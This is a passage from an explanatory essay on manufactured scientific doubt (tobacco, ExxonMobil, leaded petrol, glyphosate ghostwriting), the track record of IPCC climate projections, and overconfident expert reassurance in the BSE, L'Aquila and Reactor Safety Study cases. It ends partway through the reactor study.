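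The strategy worked without anyone having to win the scientific argument, because smokers who wanted to carry on and congressmen from tobacco states needed only some reason to think the question was still open. Javeline, in *How Policymakers Can Get a Rigorous Assessment of Scientific Opinion* (2013), says that false claims that scientists were divided delayed the debate over tobacco policy for decades. It is hard to test how much of the delay came from doubt, since nicotine addiction, governments' desire for tax revenue, and tobacco growers' powerful friends in Congress would have slowed things down anyway.

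### Oil, petrol and weedkiller

Critics have accused many other industries, recently including AI companies, of using the tobacco industry's methods. The oil company Exxon is one of the best-documented cases, because its own scientists had modelled global warming since the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 journal papers by company scientists, and compared the 16 temperature projections they found, dating from 1977 to 2003, with later temperatures.

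Ten of the company's 16 separate projections (63%) agreed with the warming that followed. Several projections shared a graph, and counting by graph or table instead gives ten out of 12 (83%). On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, and academic and government scientists expected 0.19°C.

In public the company sounded much less sure. A 1988 memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. It would be unfair to blame executives in 1982 for not knowing which projections would come true. But the most important comparison, between the company's public statements and its scientists' own stated uncertainty, doesn't require hindsight. The scientists gave their projections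 an uncertainty of about 21%, close to the 16% that independent scientists gave theirs, and that range ruled out the possibility that people were not warming the planet.

An important difference between ExxonMobil and the tobacco companies is that ExxonMobil's scientists published their work. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were journal papers, so the knowledge was not secret. Two of the three researchers behind the study have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell oil shares. They disclose this, and anyone can check their calculations using public documents.

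Leaded petrol is an older case, in which almost nobody needed to lie. In 1924 five men died at a New Jersey refinery that made tetraethyl lead, a fuel additive that stops engines from knocking. The manufacturers suspended sales, and the Surgeon General gave a committee of seven experts about seven months to investigate. The committee examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers in Ohio, and reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban.

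Lead builds up in the body over many years, and leaded petrol had been on sale for only about three. The committee members understood this problem, warned that wider use might bring dangers they had not been able to see, and asked the government to keep studying the question. The government did not fund further study. For about forty years, most of the research came from a laboratory funded by General Motors, Du Pont and the company that sold the additive. Robert Kehoe, that company's medical adviser, ran the laboratory and taught that some lead in the body was natural and harmless.

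In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had been measuring lead to date the Earth, argued that typical Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, as the United States phased out leaded petrol, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78%. The lead companies rarely had to dispute other people's findings, as the tobacco companies did, because for decades few people outside the industry were studying lead.

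Glyphosate, the weedkiller Monsanto sold as Roundup, shows how a company can publish its own writing under other people's names. In 2000 three outside scientists, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, published a review that found that Roundup posed no health risk to humans in expected use. Other papers have cited it 614 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). In 2017 a lawsuit revealed an email in which a Monsanto employee proposed that the company write another paper and that outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

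Even then, health agencies in the United States and New Zealand went on citing the review without any caveat, as Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes describe in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025). In July 2025 they asked the journal to retract the review, and it did so that autumn. The editor said theirs was the first complaint to reach him. He objected that the review appeared to have hidden co-authors and that it relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies when others existed. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replies that the acknowledgements thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions". They did, but few readers would take that to mean the company had written the paper.

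Krimsky and Gillam (2018) found more in the court documents, including payments to contract research firms to discredit unwelcome studies. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that a second publisher is now investigating two further glyphosate papers, from 2013 and 2015. Authors on both papers stand by their work, and David Kirkland, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, denies that anyone ghostwrote it.

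None of this settles whether glyphosate causes cancer. IARC classified it as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, a statement about hazard, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers it unlikely to cause cancer in people. In November 2026, researchers at the National Institutes of Health released three new analyses. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) presents them as evidence that glyphosate is linked to cancer. Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, replies that they contain no new data and that the existing data show little sign of a link. In December, PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) still described researchers as divided. Neeley (2026), in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*, reports that the EPA expects to finish an updated assessment early in 2027.

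### Telling manufactured doubt from honest dissent

A scientist who sincerely doubts a finding and a company that pretends to doubt it can use exactly the same words. Their behaviour is a better guide, and the cases above suggest five things to look at:

1. **Private belief.** Do the critics say the same thing in private as in public?
2. **Money and authorship.** Who paid for the work and who wrote it, and could a reader find out?
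3. **A rival explanation.** Do the critics propose another cause and try to test it, or do they only ask for more research?
4. **The whole of the evidence.** Do they deal with all of it, or pick at one weak study at a time?
5. **Moving standards.** When they get the evidence they asked for, do they change their minds or ask for something else?

Private belief is the most telling of the five markers, but it is usually the last to become public. Most of the cigarette companies' files were opened in the 1990s, Exxon's memos became public in 2015, and Monsanto's emails followed in 2017. The other four markers can be seen sooner but are weaker evidence, and none of the five shows that a critic is wrong.

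R. A. Fisher, who did as much as anyone to create modern statistics, rejected the link between smoking and lung cancer until his death in 1962. His case is hard to judge because he was a paid consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers, yet historians have found no sign that he secretly accepted the link. He was a devoted pipe smoker who disliked being told what to do, and he may well have taken the same view without being paid.

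Fisher also offered a real alternative, that genes might incline some people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. He looked for evidence and found that identical twins were more alike in their smoking than non-identical twins, which suggests that genes affect smoking. He also emphasized the odd result on inhaling. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, he complained that later research had "consisted very largely of the repetition of observations of the same kind". That was a fair criticism of the hospital comparisons, and a hidden cause could have affected the study of British doctors too.

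Fisher's case is weakest when all the evidence is considered together. Genes in a population don't change fast enough to multiply lung cancer deaths fifteenfold in 25 years. He said little about the animal experiments, and his twin data showed nothing like the ninefold difference that Cornfield's argument requires. Overall, he looks like an honest dissenter who was wrong and whose employers found him extremely useful. An industry that wants doubt doesn't have to invent it all, because it can find sincere critics and pay to publicize their views. "Manufactured" therefore describes a campaign better than a person, since a campaign can include people who believe what they say.

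This is also why some scientists dislike the label. If a critic's funding or company is enough to discredit an argument, nobody has to answer it, and a mistaken consensus could last a long time. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues make this case about the glyphosate review in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), which more than sixty researchers signed. They argue that the journal found no fraud or scientific flaw, that later panels with access to all the data reached similar conclusions, and that retracting such a paper is "censorship". Borgert, the organiser, adds in Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026) that academics are biased too, since a study that finds a danger is easier to publish and fund than one that finds nothing.

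Both the signatories and the critics of glyphosate have interests at stake. Borgert has worked for Monsanto and Bayer. Five signatories work or have worked for Exponent, a consulting firm, and two for Dow, a chemical company. Another is the lead author of one of the two papers now under investigation, and another edits the journal that printed it. Among the critics, one scholar seeking the retraction of those two papers has been an expert witness for people suing over Roundup, and the US health secretary, whose department oversees the National Institutes of Health, once helped to sue Monsanto. Oreskes, who co-wrote *Discerning Experts* and the ExxonMobil study, also asked for the glyphosate retraction, so the literature on manufactured doubt is less independent than it looks.

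A better reply is that the label should depend on what people did, not on what they concluded. Hiding who wrote a paper deprives readers of information they need to judge it, even if the paper is right. Borgert conceded to Undark that if the email was accurate, Monsanto's staff "probably should have been authors". Retracting a paper for that reason doesn't silence anyone, because anyone can publish the same argument under their own name, and the sixty signatories did publish theirs. By the same standard, Health Nerd's scepticism about the new analyses is ordinary dissent, because nothing suggests that Bayer was involved in it, even though it suits Bayer.

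Javeline proposes surveying the relevant experts repeatedly by a standard method, which would protect honest minorities without guessing at anyone's motives. The surveys would show how large a minority is, so that lobbies couldn't exaggerate it and majorities couldn't deny it exists. Her own team asked 2,329 environmental biologists whether people should move endangered species to cooler places.

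This reply is weak when we don't know what people did, and companies usually keep the relevant documents private for the first few decades of a dispute. Until the documents come out, a charge of manufactured doubt is partly a guess, and it is safer to answer the argument. Cornfield and colleagues did this when they addressed the claim that a hidden cause explained the link between smoking and cancer. They calculated how common that cause would have to be among smokers, and their calculation holds regardless of who was paying Fisher.

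## How accurate have the climate panel's projections been?

Many of the climate projections that ExxonMobil's executives spent years publicly dismissing as too uncertain to act on are now old enough to check against thermometer and satellite measurements. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has done well on temperature and less well on ice. In 2007 it erred in both directions on ice. Its sea-level range left out a known danger, and its date for the loss of the Himalayan glaciers was far too early.

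### How the panel works

The IPCC assesses published research but does none of its own. Its volunteer scientists work in three working groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of warming, and ways to limit it. Each group writes a report, and a synthesis report combines them. A cycle takes six to seven years. The current one began in July 2023, and governments have agreed to publish its synthesis in 2029, according to Carbon Brief.

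The work is enormous. For the physical science report of 2021, 234 authors cited about 14,000 papers and answered some 78,000 review comments. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) describes the stages that follow the first draft:

1. Outside experts review it.
2. Experts and governments review a second draft.
3. Governments review the report once more.
4. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

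Delegates work by consensus, so a single country can hold up a sentence. The scientists who wrote the chapters also attend and can refuse wording that the chapters don't support. Governments accept the chapters themselves as a whole, without negotiating the text. The panel's rules also require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", so authors may describe what a carbon tax would do but may not recommend one.

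### Temperature

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough check of old temperature projections. It tested 17 projections from 1970 to 2001, 14 from individual research papers and three from the IPCC's first three reports, of 1990, 1996 and 2001. It left the 2007 report out of the main count because ten years of later data were too few to judge it.

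For each projection, the study compared the expected rate of warming with the measured rate from the year of publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. A projection counted as a match if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates included zero. Ten of the 17 matched, including all three IPCC projections. Of the other seven, four overestimated warming and three underestimated it.

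A temperature projection can be wrong for two reasons. The modellers may have misjudged the physics of how strongly the planet responds to greenhouse gases, or they may have misjudged how much gas people would emit. Emissions depend on economic growth, technology and law, which climate scientists have no special expertise in predicting.

To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues looked at how much warming went with each unit of *forcing*. Forcing is a push on the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses, measured in watts per square metre. Their formula was:

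implied warming = 3.7 × Δ*T*/Δ*F*

Here Δ*T* is the change in temperature, Δ*F* is the change in forcing from human activity, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result is roughly how much the planet would warm by the time carbon dioxide doubled.

Suppose modellers expected forcing to rise by 0.6 watts per square metre per decade and temperature by 0.3°C, but forcing rose by 0.4 watts and temperature by 0.2°C. The projected warming would be 50% too high. But the warming per watt of forcing is 0.5°C in both cases, which implies 1.85°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the physics was right and the error came entirely from the guess about emissions.

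On this corrected measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations. The correction matters most for the projections that critics often quote. In the IPCC's 1990 projection, forcing grew 55% faster than it did in reality. That projection scores 0.63 before the correction and 0.86 after it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no warming. Of the NASA scientist James Hansen's three scenarios from 1988, the one he considered most plausible overestimated warming by about 54%. Much of that error came from assuming too much methane and too many halocarbons, the family of gases that includes CFCs, so the Montreal Protocol explains part of it.

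The correction could excuse a projection's errors, but it could also count against a projection, and in one case it did. A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell matched the measured temperatures but failed the corrected test. Several models of that period ignored the time the oceans take to warm up, which made them too sensitive, and also ignored every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. The two errors roughly cancelled. The corrected test is also closer to what governments need, because they want to know what would follow from each level of emissions they could choose.

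Fourteen out of 17 is a strong result, though slightly weaker than it sounds. The models share a lot of physics, so their successes are not independent. Recent projections also have wide ranges, which makes it easier for them to pass. The 2001 report, for example, scores 0.81 on the uncorrected scale, with a range from 0.15 to 0.98.

The panel also bases its projections on more than model results. By 2021, some of the newest models were simulating faster warming than the historical record supported. The panel combined the model results with observations and other evidence, and projected less warming than a plain average of the models would have given.

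### Sea level since the 1990s

Sea level is harder to project because it depends on the expansion of the oceans as they warm, on mountain glaciers, and on the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues compared the projections in the IPCC's 1996 report with thirty years of satellite measurements. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the report's most likely projection for those thirty years was a rise of almost 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by 9.

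The 1996 report underestimated the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by more than 2 centimetres, but its projected total was only about 1 centimetre too low, so it must have overestimated other contributions by about a centimetre. As with the models of the 1970s, some of the accuracy came from errors that cancelled out, and there is no reason to expect that to continue as the ice sheets lose more ice.

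Whether the 1996 projection was "spot on" also depends on whose measurement one uses. PreventionWeb's *The rate of global sea level rise doubled* gives a rise of 11.1 centimetres from 1993 to the end of 2023, which would make the projection about 3 centimetres too low. On either measurement, the projection was roughly right but too low. The rate of rise also increased from about 2.1 to 4.5 millimetres a year over the period, so an error in the ice-sheet part of a projection will matter more in the coming decades than it did in the past three.

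### The 2007 sea-level range

An ice sheet loses ice in two main ways. Some melts at the surface, and modellers can estimate this from temperature and snowfall. The rest flows into the sea through glaciers, at a speed that depends on conditions under the ice and on the floating shelves that hold the glaciers back. In 2002 the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up several times over. The ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce this kind of behaviour.

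The scientists who wrote the 2007 report therefore knew about a process that could raise the sea, but had no model of it that they trusted. They also had little other work to draw on. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) found no new projections of global sea level published between the 2001 and 2007 reports. Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer interviewed people who had worked on the report and concluded in 2012 that the writers had found it too difficult to agree on a range for West Antarctica, partly because of the new observations and partly because of how the IPCC had chosen and organised the writing teams.

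The panel's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, excluding rapid changes in ice flow. The table's heading stated this exclusion, and the text explained that faster flow might add 0.1 to 0.2 metres if it grew in step with temperature, that larger amounts were possible, and that the panel could not give an upper bound. But 0.59 was the highest number in the table, and it looked like an upper limit. Garner and colleagues observe that the caveats in IPCC reports tend to be left out of the headline numbers.

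Their database makes it possible to set the 2007 range beside the others:

| IPCC report | Projected rise by about 2100 | Treatment of the ice sheets |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.31–1.10 m | Assumed stable, with small changes from melting and snowfall |
| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 m | Left out changes in West Antarctic ice flow, as very unlikely to add much |
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m | Left out faster flow in Greenland and West Antarctica |
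| 2013 | 0.26–0.82 m | Included some faster flow, and mentioned a possible collapse separately |

The ranges are not directly comparable. Those of 1990 and 2001 cover the extremes across all emissions scenarios, while the 2007 range leaves out the top and bottom 5% of each scenario. The 2013 range covers even less, because the panel thought there was at least a 66% chance that the true figure would fall inside it, which leaves up to a third of the probability outside.

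Garner and colleagues attribute the fall in the worst-case sea-level projection, from 0.88 metres in 2001 to 0.59 metres in 2007, mainly to the omission of ice flow. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 2001 report left out West Antarctic ice flow too. The 2007 report noted that the 2001 range would have been similar to its own if both had treated uncertainty the same way. A coastal engineer who compared the two tables would have thought that the worst case had shrunk by a third, at a time when glaciologists were becoming more worried.

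Leaving a term out of a sum has the same effect as setting it to zero. The ozone modellers had done this with the reactions on cloud particles, but they didn't know the reactions mattered. The climate panel's scientists knew in 2007 that ice flow mattered, but they didn't know how much. Any number they chose would have been easy to attack, yet leaving ice flow out set it to zero, which was probably the one value that none of them believed.

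The IPCC's graph of future sea level now has a separate dashed curve for ice-sheet processes that are unlikely but that scientists can't rule out, next to the shaded ranges for likely outcomes. In 2021 the panel also warned that, with very high emissions, a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 was possible. Evidence from the distant past gives some reason to take such figures seriously. About 120,000 years ago the world was 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than before industrialization, and the sea was probably several metres higher than today, according to *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025). That evidence doesn't depend on ice-sheet models, but it is a poor guide to how fast the sea could rise within a century.

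The extra curve is most useful to people who can tolerate very little risk. The "likely" range may be enough for someone choosing where to build a beach café, but someone siting a nuclear power station needs to know about the top few per cent of outcomes, and the "likely" range contains no information about the highest 17%.

### Do such panels err towards caution?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that scientists usually err by understating risks, although climate sceptics have often accused the IPCC of alarmism. They call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They think scientists value restraint, scepticism and moderation, so they hesitate to publish alarming predictions even when the evidence supports them. Their cases include ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They say under-prediction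 has been a particular problem in the IPCC's reports on physical science.

The temperature record is a fair test of whether a culture of restraint makes projections too low, since warming is the most dramatic prediction of all. Hausfather and colleagues found no sign that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming, and the IPCC's 1990 projection was on the high side. Only three of the 17 projections they evaluated came from the IPCC, so the test is weaker for the panel than for climate scientists in general. Brysse and colleagues can also reply that they claimed a bias in only some aspects of climate change.

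Sea level better supports the argument that the panel's projections are too low. Garner and colleagues found that most individual studies of high-emissions scenarios had higher upper estimates than the panel's. In a 2014 survey, most experts also expected more sea-level rise by 2100 than the likely range in the panel's 2013 report. Some of the gap arises because the panel's likely range stops at about the 83rd percentile, while many studies go up to the 95th, so the panel's top figure would be lower even if everyone held identical views. A higher estimate also isn't necessarily a better one, since sea level in 2100 is still unknown.

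Individual studies also narrowed their upper estimates of sea-level rise, from 1.3 to 1.8 metres in the 1980s to 0.6 to 0.9 metres by 2007. Since 2013 these estimates have spread out again, from 0.5 to 2.5 metres. Garner and colleagues suggest that the field narrowed its estimates too early, just before satellites showed how quickly the ice could change. A panel that accurately summarised the published studies in 2007 would have repeated that mistake.

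RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, accepts that the ice-sheet projections were too low but offers another explanation, that scientists prefer quantitative to qualitative reasoning and so leave out what they can describe but not calculate. If so, the error can go in either direction depending on what is left out, whereas a general tendency toward caution would explain only underestimates. Leaving out ice flow makes the projected sea level too low, and leaving out the slow warming of the oceans made the models of the 1970s too sensitive.

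The evidence favours RealClimate's explanation, although both could be partly true and both sides have a stake in the answer. Gavin Schmidt, a founder of the blog, also co-wrote the temperature study. Oreskes and Oppenheimer wrote both the caution paper and the interview study of the 2007 report. Which explanation is right affects how a reader would correct the panel's estimates. A reader could adjust for constant caution by adding something to every estimate, but if panels leave out what they can't calculate, the reader has to find out what is missing and in which direction it would change the estimate.

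### The Himalayan glaciers

The other famous error of 2007 overstated the danger. The chapter on Asia in the report on the effects of warming gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, or perhaps sooner, if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick. Four glaciologists later calculated in *Science* that, to disappear by 2035, the glaciers would have to lose ice about 25 times as fast as they had in the previous few decades.

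The 2035 date came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF. WWF had taken it from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*, which relied on remarks by one Indian glaciologist, Syed Hasnain. No peer-reviewed study supported it. The chapter's next sentence contradicted it, with the glaciers shrinking to a fifth of their area by 2035 rather than disappearing. Reviewers had queried the passage, and the Japanese government had asked how certain the claim was, but the authors left the date in.

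The IPCC was also slow to correct the mistake. In late 2009 an Indian government paper questioned the alarm about the glaciers, and the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the panel's leaders withdrew the date and expressed regret that the authors hadn't followed the panel's procedures. The date had never appeared in the summary for policymakers, but newspapers around the world covered the mistake, which made many people wonder what else was wrong.

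The Dutch environmental assessment agency reviewed the regional chapters of the same report that year. It found no errors that undermined the main conclusions, but it thought the summaries stressed the harmful effects of warming more than the full range of effects. The agency itself had supplied one of the errors, a statement that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level, when the correct figure is 26%.

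The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, a body that represents national science academies, to review how the panel worked. A committee under the economist Harold Shapiro reported in August 2010. It judged the assessment process successful overall but thought that the management had not kept up with the size of the job. It recommended:

- an executive committee that could act between the panel's full meetings, for example when someone reports an error
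- a conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC had never had
- stronger powers for the review editors, whose job is to see that authors deal with reviewers' comments
- stricter handling of sources outside the scientific journals
- more consistent use of the IPCC's scale of likelihood words, since some authors had expressed high confidence in vague statements with little evidence behind them.

The IPCC adopted most of this over the next two years, along with a written procedure for correcting errors. The reforms suited the glacier mistake well, because the reviewers had done their job but nobody had made the authors respond. They were less relevant to the sea-level range, where the authors had followed the rules, used respectable sources and stated their caveat, but readers still got the wrong impression.

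### What government approval buys and costs

Neither mistake came from the governments' line-by-line session, so neither supports the criticism that political interference causes the panel's errors. Scientists decided to leave out ice flow, and the glacier date was in a chapter that delegates accepted without going through the text.

In Berlin in April 2014, delegates removed several graphs from the summary of a climate panel report because the graphs grouped countries' emissions by income, which might have affected negotiations over who should cut most. The graphs stayed in the full report, where far fewer officials would see them. Readers of the summary lost useful information, but the removal did not introduce a false statement, and anyone could find out what was missing.

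Governments have a hard time disowning wording they have approved. In Madrid in 1995, after long objections from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, delegates approved a sentence saying that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". The wording was weak, but oil exporters had accepted it. According to Carbon Brief, analysts have also credited the panel's 2013 and 2014 reports with informing the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C.

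The most important problem at present is delay. Governments also control the panel's budget and timetable, and they have been deadlocked over the dates of the next three reports since January 2024. They disagree about whether the reports should be ready for the "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a climate summit in late 2028. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports that many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour and let more countries take part.

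The argument about participation has some merit, although several of the countries that want more time sell or burn a great deal of fossil fuel and may partly be obstructing. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) points out that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, which leaves less than three years before the technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Small science ministries do struggle to review thousands of pages in a few weeks. But the least developed countries, which have the smallest ministries, are asking for the faster schedule.

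In all four timetables that delegates argued over in October 2026, the physical science report comes out in April or May 2028. The timetables differ on the reports about the effects of warming and ways to limit it. Those would appear between July and October 2028 in the faster timetables, and in April 2029 or later in the slowest. None of the four would let governments keep the physical science out of the stocktake, but the slowest would keep out the two reports that bear most directly on what each country should do.

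The dispute then spread to the budget, because some countries objected to spending plans that seemed to favour one timetable. Without a 2027 budget, the panel would have had to suspend some of its work at the end of the year. Governments agreed on a partial budget at an online meeting in early December. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that the chairman, Jim Skea, called the deal a "severe compromise", and that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the panel's cheerful press release "misleading". More than 30 African countries had warned before the meeting that poor electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to join, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to.

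The governments put off deciding the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said that all three reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the dates before the end of 2026. The stocktake will therefore probably go ahead without at least one of the reports, and its negotiators will have to rely on assessments from 2022 in place of any that are missing.

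## How have expert committees given more reassurance than the evidence allowed?

The climate panel's 2007 sea-level table left out fast-moving ice, but the panel noted this in the table's heading. British ministers were less careful with the scientific advice they received on mad cow disease (BSE). In 1989, four scientists advised them that harm to people was most unlikely, but warned that if they were wrong, the consequences would be extremely serious. For the next seven years, ministers and officials kept repeating the judgement, mostly without the warning.

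### Mad cow disease

Government vets identified BSE, an always fatal disease that leaves a cow's brain full of tiny holes, in November 1986. Within about a year John Wilesmith, the agriculture ministry's epidemiologist, had traced it to feed containing the ground-up remains of other animals. In 1988 the government asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a working party on what the disease might mean for animals and people. The other members were a virologist, a neurologist and a veterinary scientist, and none of the four specialised in diseases of this kind.

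They had no direct evidence about people, so they reasoned from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep:

1. BSE is probably scrapie that has passed to cattle in their feed.
2. People have eaten sheep with scrapie for more than two hundred years without any sign of harm.
3. BSE will therefore probably not harm people either.

This was a sensible guess, but nobody had tested whether BSE began as scrapie, and even if it did, it might have changed in cattle. In February 1989, Southwood and his colleagues reported that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. In the next sentence they added that if they were wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

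The Southwood working party's advice on BSE was more cautious than its main conclusion. It had already told the government to destroy visibly sick cattle, and it now wanted manufacturers to keep certain offal out of baby food and doctors to watch for unusual cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. But it did not advise keeping the brains of apparently healthy cattle out of adults' food, although infected cattle look healthy for years. Southwood told *New Scientist* in 1996 that the group had considered such a ban a "no-goer" with the ministry. If so, the report was based partly on political judgement, and readers could not tell which parts were.

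In November 1989, the government went further than its advisers and banned the riskiest offal, including brain and spinal cord, from human food. After that, the claim that beef was safe depended on slaughterhouses removing those parts properly. Ministers seldom explained this. Instead, according to the BSE Inquiry, the government kept telling people that there was no evidence BSE could pass to humans.

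Evidence against the scrapie argument soon appeared. In May 1990 vets reported that a Siamese cat had died of a disease like BSE. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so the new disease could apparently infect animals that scrapie could not. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras, and the chief medical officer announced that everyone could eat British beef safely. The working party had also expected 17,000 to 20,000 cases in cattle before the epidemic died out. Vets had confirmed about 24,000 by the end of 1990, and the total eventually passed 180,000. The error in the cattle forecast was a good reason to re-examine the argument, though it didn't prove that the forecast about people was also wrong.

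That was true for years, but it meant very little because related human diseases can take decades to develop. NCJDRSU counts no deaths from the new human disease before 1995 and three that year. Deaths peaked at 28 in 2000, and the most recent was in 2016. By February 2025 the total was 178, with no known patients still alive. Doctors noticed the disease as early as they did largely because Southwood's group had asked for someone to watch for it.

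Lord Phillips, the judge who led the official inquiry, reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing a panic. He still called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, because people felt betrayed when the government reversed its position in March 1996. He also criticised Southwood's group for not properly explaining the basis of its conclusions, and noted that others later cited its provisional opinion as if it were established science.

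Phillips found that the reassurance had weakened the precautions too. Many of the people responsible for carrying them out did not believe BSE threatened human life, so they were less strict than they should have been. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as fit to eat. No one can say how many deaths the lax enforcement caused. Many of the victims probably caught the disease before the offal ban, so better enforcement could not have helped them.

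### L'Aquila

In Britain the caveat disappeared over several years. In L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, an official reassured the public before the experts had met.

Small earthquakes had shaken the area for months, and a local technician was alarming people with predictions based on radon gas. On 31 March the national civil protection department brought a panel of scientists to the city for a meeting that lasted about an hour. According to the minutes, the seismologists said a large earthquake was unlikely but that they couldn't rule one out. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, had already told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger, because the small tremors were releasing energy. He agreed with the interviewer that people could relax with a glass of wine.

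The claim about energy was wrong. Small tremors release very little of it, and a cluster of them slightly raises the chance of a big earthquake, though usually to well under 1%. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people. Some families said they would normally have slept outdoors after that night's tremors but had stayed inside because of the reassurance.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors had accused them of assessing the risk carelessly and reassuring the public without good grounds, though newspapers around the world reported that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the other six in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year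 later. The appeal judges considered him alone responsible for the false reassurance. That seems fair on the criminal charge, though a seismologist who heard the claim about energy could have corrected it in public.

In 2020 the World Health Organization denied that the coronavirus was airborne, and it found that blanket denial hard to withdraw. A numerical estimate is easier to revise, but a very small one can be just as falsely reassuring.

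### The Reactor Safety Study

In August 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of how likely a serious reactor accident was. According to Hendrie (1979), who chaired the agency that later took over regulation, the study was meant to advise Congress on extending or changing the Price-Anderson Act. That law limits how much the industry has to pay after an accident.

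Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study. Too few reactors had run for long enough to give a rate of meltdowns, so his team calculated one from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves:

1. They chose a starting event, such as a burst cooling pipe, and estimated how often it would happen.
2. They listed the safety systems that should respond, in order, and drew a branch for each one working and another for it failing. Engineers call this diagram an event tree.
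3. For each system they worked backwards to the broken parts and human slips that could disable it. This second diagram, a fault tree, gave the chance that the system would fail.
4. They multiplied the probabilities along each branch, then added up the branches that ended in a melted core.

In an example with invented numbers, a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of running a reactor. The emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and so does the containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material. The chance of all three in a given year is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in ten million. The method can therefore produce probabilities too small to check against experience with real reactors.

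The multiplication is right only if the second and third failures are independent. Suppose one in ten cooling failures comes from a power cut that also disables the containment. The containment then fails in about 11% of cooling failures instead of 1%, so the accident is about 11 times as likely. Engineers call this a common cause failure. One happened in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, when a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables, and the fire disabled many of one reactor's safety systems at once.

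Errors in the probabilities also multiply. If each of the three probabilities could be ten times too low, their product could be a thousand times too low. If the errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel out, and the likely error would be closer to a factor of fifty. Rasmussen's team estimated that its accident probabilities were uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction.

The final report of October 1975 estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to its executive summary, a hundred reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill a thousand people. The regulator's press release, which Hendrie quotes, put a nearby resident's annual risk of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion. It also described nuclear plants as about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

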